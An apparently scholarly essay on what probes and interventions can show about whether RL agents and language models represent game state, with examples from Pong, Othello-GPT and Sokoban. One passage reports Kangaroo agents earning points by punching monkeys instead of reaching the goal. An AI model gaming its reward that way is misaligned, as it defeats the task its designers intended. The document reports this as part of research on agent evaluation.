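Changing only how objects move is a better test for a missing variable than changing how they look. When the Pong opponent stands still, the ball and paddles look the same, but the relation between their positions changes. Making the opponent invisible is less informative because it removes the cue but also produces a screen that never appeared in training.

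The clearest case is the Pong agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* that receive the objects' properties, such as their coordinates, as a list of numbers. They won every point in the ordinary game and lost every point when the opponent stood still. Fragile vision can't explain this failure, because these agents don't process images. Agents that saw only the objects, with the background masked out, dropped from 21 to 20 in the same test, though Blüml and colleagues measured a larger drop, from 18 to 12, for agents of this type. The form of the input evidently affects whether training produces the shortcut.

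Even the agents without vision may have failed for another reason. A network that does follow the ball might still produce poor outputs when it receives a combination of positions that never occurred in training. The decision trees of Delfosse and colleagues help because a reader can see in them that the action depends on the opponent's paddle. For an ordinary network, a more direct test would be to place the ball and the opponent's paddle at different heights and record which one the agent's paddle follows.

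Some drops occur because a change to the game removes the agents' main source of points, not because of perception or missing variables. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but Delfosse and colleagues point out that punching monkeys on the way earns more points. The PPO agents had learned to do what earned more points, and their score fell from 13,525 to 0 in a HackAtari version without monkeys or other dangers.

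### What a stand-in implies about the agent's model

An agent that relies on a shortcut is not a counterexample in either the original or the modified version of its environment. In ordinary Pong it performs well, but it has little need for the ball's height because the opponent's paddle provides nearly the same information. When the opponent stands still, the ball's height does matter, but the agent performs badly. Similarly, the coin's position in CoinRun adds no information during training, and the agent fails when the position does matter. Both are cases of the duplicated information that Jong and Stone describe.

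Reliance on a shortcut is poor evidence that an agent has no model of its world. In Pong, the opponent's paddle is part of the environment state, and an agent that relies on it has learned a real regularity of the game. But the agent has not learned that the ball's movement causes the paddle's. The regularity therefore disappears when someone interferes with the paddle, and the agent does not anticipate this. Richens and Everitt's theorem requires this causal knowledge only of agents that adapt to many such changes, which these agents do not.

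The results show that an agent can win almost every game of Pong while its policy depends on something other than the ball. A high score is therefore not enough to conclude that the agent follows the ball as a person would, though people often assume this.

Stand-ins can also mislead researchers who use probes. Suppose an agent's features encoded the height of the opponent's paddle but not the ball's. With a correlation of 0.996 between the two heights, a linear probe for the ball's height would reach an R² of about 0.99 on frames from random play, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the agent represents the ball. The correlation may be lower in a strong agent's games, because a kill shot scores by moving too fast for the opponent's paddle to follow.

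The shortcut doesn't explain the low probe scores that Anand and colleagues found in Pong, because the opponent's paddle was one of their labelled variables. An agent that encoded the paddle's height in an easily readable form should have scored well on at least that variable. A researcher can find out which object a successful probe is tracking by testing it on frames where the opponent stands still. If the features encode only the paddle, the probe's output will match the paddle's height even when the ball is at a different height.

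## What a failed probe can and cannot show

A poor probe score shows that one kind of read-out, fitted on a limited number of examples at one place in a network, did not recover a variable. The broader conclusion that the agent lacks the variable needs evidence from other read-outs, places and ways of fitting. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim about linear representations is well defined only for a stated model, location, definition of the variable and dataset. The same holds for a claim that no such representation exists.

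### Information that a probe can use

Mutual information measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, assuming unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with this assumption using encrypted messages. Intercepted messages have high mutual information with an opponent's plans because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but a reader with ordinary computing power learns nothing from them.

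Xu and colleagues therefore limit the reader to a set V of allowed predictors. The uncertainty that remains about Y after seeing X is the average surprise of the best predictor in the set,

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[−log f(y | x)],

and usable information is the amount by which seeing X lowers it:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

V-information equals ordinary mutual information when V contains every possible predictor, and R² times the variance of Y when V contains only linear regressions with a fixed error variance. The R² of a linear probe therefore measures linearly usable information.

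The two quantities can differ by the largest possible amount. Suppose feature a is 1 when the ball is in the upper half of the court, feature b is 1 when the paddle is in the upper half, and all four combinations are equally common. Let y be the exclusive-or of a and b, so y is 1 when the ball and paddle are in different halves.

Together, a and b determine y, so they carry all of its one bit of information. But y is 1 half the time whatever a is, and half the time whatever b is. A fitted linear probe gives both features a weight of zero and answers "fifty-fifty" on every frame. (A line drawn by hand could classify three of the four combinations correctly, but the usual fitting rule penalises confident mistakes too heavily to choose it.)

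If the next layer computes y and outputs it as a separate feature, the linearly usable information about y rises from zero to one bit. A probe's score can therefore improve from one layer to the next, even though mutual information with the screen cannot increase.

How much a linear probe's failure shows also depends on what follows the probed layer. In the middle of a network, later layers may still be able to decode a variable that the probe cannot. The failure is more informative in the Atari agents of Anand and colleagues, because the final linear layer can extract no more than the probe can. Even then, the agent may need only some function of the labelled variable.

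### The wrong form: Othello-GPT

The best-known false negative comes from Othello-GPT, a language model rather than a reinforcement learning agent, but one that researchers probed in much the same way. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it on move lists from 20 million random games of Othello to predict a legal next move. It never saw a board or the rules. Its first choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. Memorisation can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with one of the four opening moves had an error rate of only 0.02%.

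Li and colleagues then fitted probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. The lowest error of the linear probes was 20.4% on the trained network and 26.7% on the untrained one. Othello-GPT thus seemed to have learned little about the board when judged by the method used for the Atari agents, a linear probe with an untrained baseline. But probes with one hidden layer reached an error of 1.7% on the trained network and only 25.4% on the untrained one, so the extra power of the probe was not enough to explain the result.

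In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network with different labels. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the other player ("yours"), and a linear probe was now almost always right. The table gives the lowest error at any layer.

| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
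|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white or empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white or empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | mine, yours or empty | not tried | 0.4% |

A disc's colour is again an exclusive-or, here of ownership and turn. The disc is black if it belongs to the player to move and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. Activations that encode ownership and turn along two separate directions fully determine the colour, but no weighted sum of the two gives it. Most of the linear colour probes' score probably came from distinguishing empty squares from occupied ones.

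Both teams also checked that the network used this information. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction to the activations to flip a disc, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them learn the board's layout.

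A linear probe can also miss information stored in other codes. Lee and colleagues list language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, and a GRU, the type of network in most of Allchin's agents, that encodes a symbol's position in concentric layers. Zhang found an example in an Atari network by probing a late layer of DIAMOND, one of the two frame-predicting networks in that study, for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout. The linear probe had an R² of −0.27, while a small nonlinear probe reached 0.91. In Pong, a linear probe at the same layer reached 0.95, so the same architecture can encode information differently in different games.

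### The wrong place

A variable can be easy to decode from one part of a network and missing from another. In DIAMOND's early layers, linear probes for the Breakout ball did worse than guessing the average, with an R² as low as −1.45, while probes in the network's narrow middle reached 0.81. Zhang suspects that connections skipping the middle carry simpler information around it. In such a network, a variable missing from one layer may still reach the output by another route.

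*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* shows why the last layer can be a poor place to probe. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict sequences produced by small hidden processes, so they could calculate the exact belief an ideal observer would hold after each symbol. One process repeatedly produces two random bits followed by their exclusive-or. An ideal observer of this process can hold 36 different beliefs, many of which imply the same prediction for the next symbol.

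A linear regression on the last layer did not recover these beliefs, but a regression on all the layers together did. The distances between the recovered beliefs matched those between the true ones with an R² of 0.95. Differences in the next-symbol predictions gave an R² of only 0.31, so the network had kept distinctions it did not need for predicting the next symbol. For a process whose beliefs differ in their immediate predictions, a regression on the last layer was enough.

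An agent's last layer is similar, since it produces the current action. If the agent has a memory, information missing from this layer can stay in the recurrent state and affect a later action. The blind navigation agents held their floor plans in the recurrent state, so a probe on the current observation would have missed them.

A search for state information should also include the observation. An agent that can see its paddle on every frame does not need to store the paddle's position between frames, so someone who searched only its memory would wrongly conclude that it lacks this information.

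### The wrong protocol

Two probes of the same type can disagree because of how researchers fitted them. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) describes a case from a reproduction of LeWorldModel, a method that learns a world model from images. Singh trained several versions in an environment where a point moves between two rooms joined by a door. A linear probe for the point's position, logged during training, had an R² between 0.992 and 0.997 for one version and between 0.931 and 0.953 for another. This gap looks like a real difference in what the two versions represent.

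Singh then repaired a normalisation fault in both networks and probed them on the same 4,000 frames. They scored 0.9977 and 0.9971, and both scored 0.9994 with a nonlinear probe. Singh's explanation is that the probe in the training logs used far fewer frames. It was a ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and with few examples and 192 features the penalty dominated the fit.

The penalty can also distort the untrained baseline. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) decoded the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes from DINOv3, a large image network. The average R² was 0.88 for the trained network. For an untrained copy, it was 0.33 with a fixed penalty but 0.66 when cross-validation chose the penalty. A fixed penalty lowers R² more for variables that account for little of the features' variance, because decoding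 them takes large weights.

In the Atari study, Anand and colleagues stopped fitting each probe early, which can have much the same effect as a penalty on large weights. A longer fit might have recovered variables outside the few directions in which an agent's activations vary most, but nobody has checked. The benchmark also counts any prediction other than the exact byte value as an error, which makes the result harder to interpret.

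### Good scores that mean little

False positives matter even to someone interested only in failures, because a variable is judged weakly decodable relative to another score, and that score may be inflated.

#### Rich features decode almost anything

Kutluozen and colleagues show that a linear probe can recover practically any smooth variable from a network with enough random features. In their simulation, they scrambled two numbers through a nonlinear function and fed the result to random networks. A probe could decode the two numbers almost perfectly from an untrained network with about 100 units, as it could from a trained one. Training can therefore lower an agent's probe score below an untrained network's by replacing a rich, indiscriminate mixture of features with a narrower one. Such a drop shows that the variable became harder for the probe to decode, but not that training removed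 anything the agent had been using.

The paper proposes also running the regression backwards, predicting the features from the variables. A high "reverse R²" means that the variables explain most of the variance in the features. In the simulation, three networks with 1,024 units all had an ordinary R² of about 1. Their reverse R² was about 0.2 for the untrained network, 0.78 for a trained one, and 0.99 for one trained with a penalty on large weights. The trained DINOv3 had a reverse R² of only 0.18, compared with 0.02 for its untrained copy.

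Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that high probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a linear representation. It isn't necessary because a network can represent more variables than it has dimensions, each with its own direction, and the overlap between those directions can make a linear probe fail.

#### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe with hidden layers can avoid a false negative like the one in Othello, but it may succeed by learning the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* measures this risk as selectivity, the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on arbitrary ones. To create the arbitrary labels, it assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which the word keeps wherever it appears, so a probe can predict these labels only by memorising the assignments.

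The linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer was about as accurate on the real labels but scored 92.8% on the arbitrary ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real labels. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

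Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. The language model's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second had higher selectivity, at 31.4. The first layer's higher accuracy may have come from how easily the probe could identify individual words there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are too different from the real task. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best solution is pure memorisation. The method is also poorly suited to games, because exact frames seldom recur and a memorised label doesn't help with new ones.

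A flexible probe is still the right tool for testing whether state information is absent. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that a sufficiently powerful probe can produce a positive result by itself. A positive result from such a probe therefore needs a control. If the probe has enough data and trains properly, its power does not similarly produce negative results, so its failure is stronger evidence of absence than a linear probe's failure.

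#### The current state without the dynamics

A perfect probe score for the current state does not show whether a network can predict the next one. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, demonstrated this on a task where a cart has to swing up and balance a pole. They gave a planner the exact state and the true simulator, then added noise to the simulator's predictions. Probes still recovered the state with an R² of 1, but the reward fell. When they first passed the state through an invertible nonlinear function, linear probes did badly even without noise, while nonlinear probes still had an R² of 1.

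Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider test dynamics directly by comparing a model's prediction of its own internal state several steps ahead with the internal state it infers once those steps have happened. Two well-known agents with built-in world models, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, earned high rewards on three simple control tasks even though their predictions soon went wrong. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider note that the agents' policy and value networks could hold predictive information that the explicit model lacks. A poor result for the part that an agent's designers call the world model therefore does not show that the whole agent lacks this information.

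### Three grades of evidence

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan et al., 2026) separates three claims that researchers often confuse. The first term, "weak decodability", means a modest kind of success, though it sounds like a poor score.

- **Weak decodability:** a probe recovers the variable on new data of the same kind as its training data.
- **Strong decodability:** the same probe, without refitting, stays accurate when someone alters the input in a way that changes the variable.
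- **Steerability:** shifting the activations so that the probe reads a different value makes the network act as if the variable had that value.

For a linear probe with weights w, the shift is

z′ = z + ((new value − old value) / ‖w‖²) w,

where z is the list of activations.

The study tested π0.5, a network that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. A linear probe on an early layer recovered task progress, measured as the fraction of the task remaining, with an R² of 0.95. The study then changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, and kept the images the same. The robot was now making no progress on the stated task, but the probe's output hardly changed. The output apparently depended on what the arm was doing and not on the instruction.

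A second probe, fitted partly on swapped instructions, did respond to them, but its R² on ordinary data was only 0.33. Bhardwaj and colleagues count this as strong decodability. The evidence is weaker than their own definition requires, because the probe was fitted partly on the same kind of change it was tested on.

Steering failed: shifting the early layer to add 20% more progress did not change the progress decoded by probes on later layers or move the robot's actions toward those of a later stage. This null result, too, covers only one direction at one layer. A different edit might have worked, so the result doesn't prove that the network makes no use of progress.

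Most probe scores for game-playing agents concern only the first grade. Testing a Pong probe on frames where the opponent stands still would address the second grade.

### A positive case: planning in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used the same tools to find sophisticated representations in an agent trained on reward alone. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no component for predicting the environment. It has a three-layer recurrent memory that it updates three times before each move.

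Bush and colleagues probed for the agent's future moves, since the agent receives the whole board as input and probing for the boxes' current positions would have been pointless. For every square, they trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that a layer holds for that square. These probes did far better than probes on the board itself, so the predictions were not simply present in the input.

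Across the whole board, the decoded directions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra updates, these routes became steadily more accurate.

In the last test, Bush and colleagues edited the plans. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They added the probe's "never" direction to squares on the short route and the appropriate movement direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, compared with edits of similar size along random directions.

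| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random edit | Box's route | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits often worked too, and their success varied widely between draws, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the squares in any way. But the gap is large at every layer, which is good evidence that the agent acts on the plans the probes decode.

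The agent therefore predicts some consequences of its own actions without any built-in model. This is less than a world model as Richens and colleagues define it, because the probes recover what the agent will do and where the boxes will go, but not the probabilities of the outcomes of any action in any state. The network's layout also matches the grid square for square, which made it easy to know where to probe. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

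The search succeeded because the researchers guessed the right variables. With worse guesses, their probes could have failed repeatedly even though the agent was planning.

### Making a null result informative

*Excess Separability* called a failed probe weak evidence that the information is absent. *Representation in large language models* (2025) holds that if all attempted probes fail, this is strong, though defeasible, evidence that the information is missing. The two positions are compatible because the strength of the evidence depends on how varied the probes were. Anand and colleagues took the first two of the steps below, and Allchin took most of them.

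1. **Set a supervised ceiling.** Train the same architecture on the true labels, with the same frames and the same scoring.
2. **Set an untrained floor.** Probe several copies with random weights, and choose the penalty separately for each network, so that the comparison does not depend on which one the penalty happens to suit.
3. **Try nonlinear probes and other labels.** Start with small hidden layers and add units until the score stops improving. Use a control task to check any success. Relabel the variable relative to the agent as well, as the Othello studies did with "mine" and "yours".
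4. **Search the whole agent.** Probe each layer separately and all of them together, along with the recurrent state, any notes the agent can write and read back, and the observation. If even the full history of observations does not contain the variable, no agent could have inferred it.
5. **Measure errors in the game's units.** Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider report average errors in physical units, and as a percentage of the error of a probe fitted to shuffled values. In Pong, the natural unit is the pixel, and half the height of the paddle is a sensible yardstick, since a smaller error may not cost the agent the ball.
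6. **Show that the variable matters.** Calculate or estimate the best return an agent could get without it. In a large game, one can hide the variable from the input and train a new agent. If the new agent does just as well, the variable's absence from the original one is unremarkable.
7. **Test behaviour.** Change the variable, hold everything else fixed, and record the agent's action. For the Pong ball, this means moving the ball while the opponent's paddle stays where it is. An agent's actions depend only on its activations and on chance, so if they reliably follow the ball, information about the ball must have reached the output, whatever the probes found. If they don't change where the best action does, the null result has independent support, as long as the altered screen is close enough to those in training that the agent can still read it.
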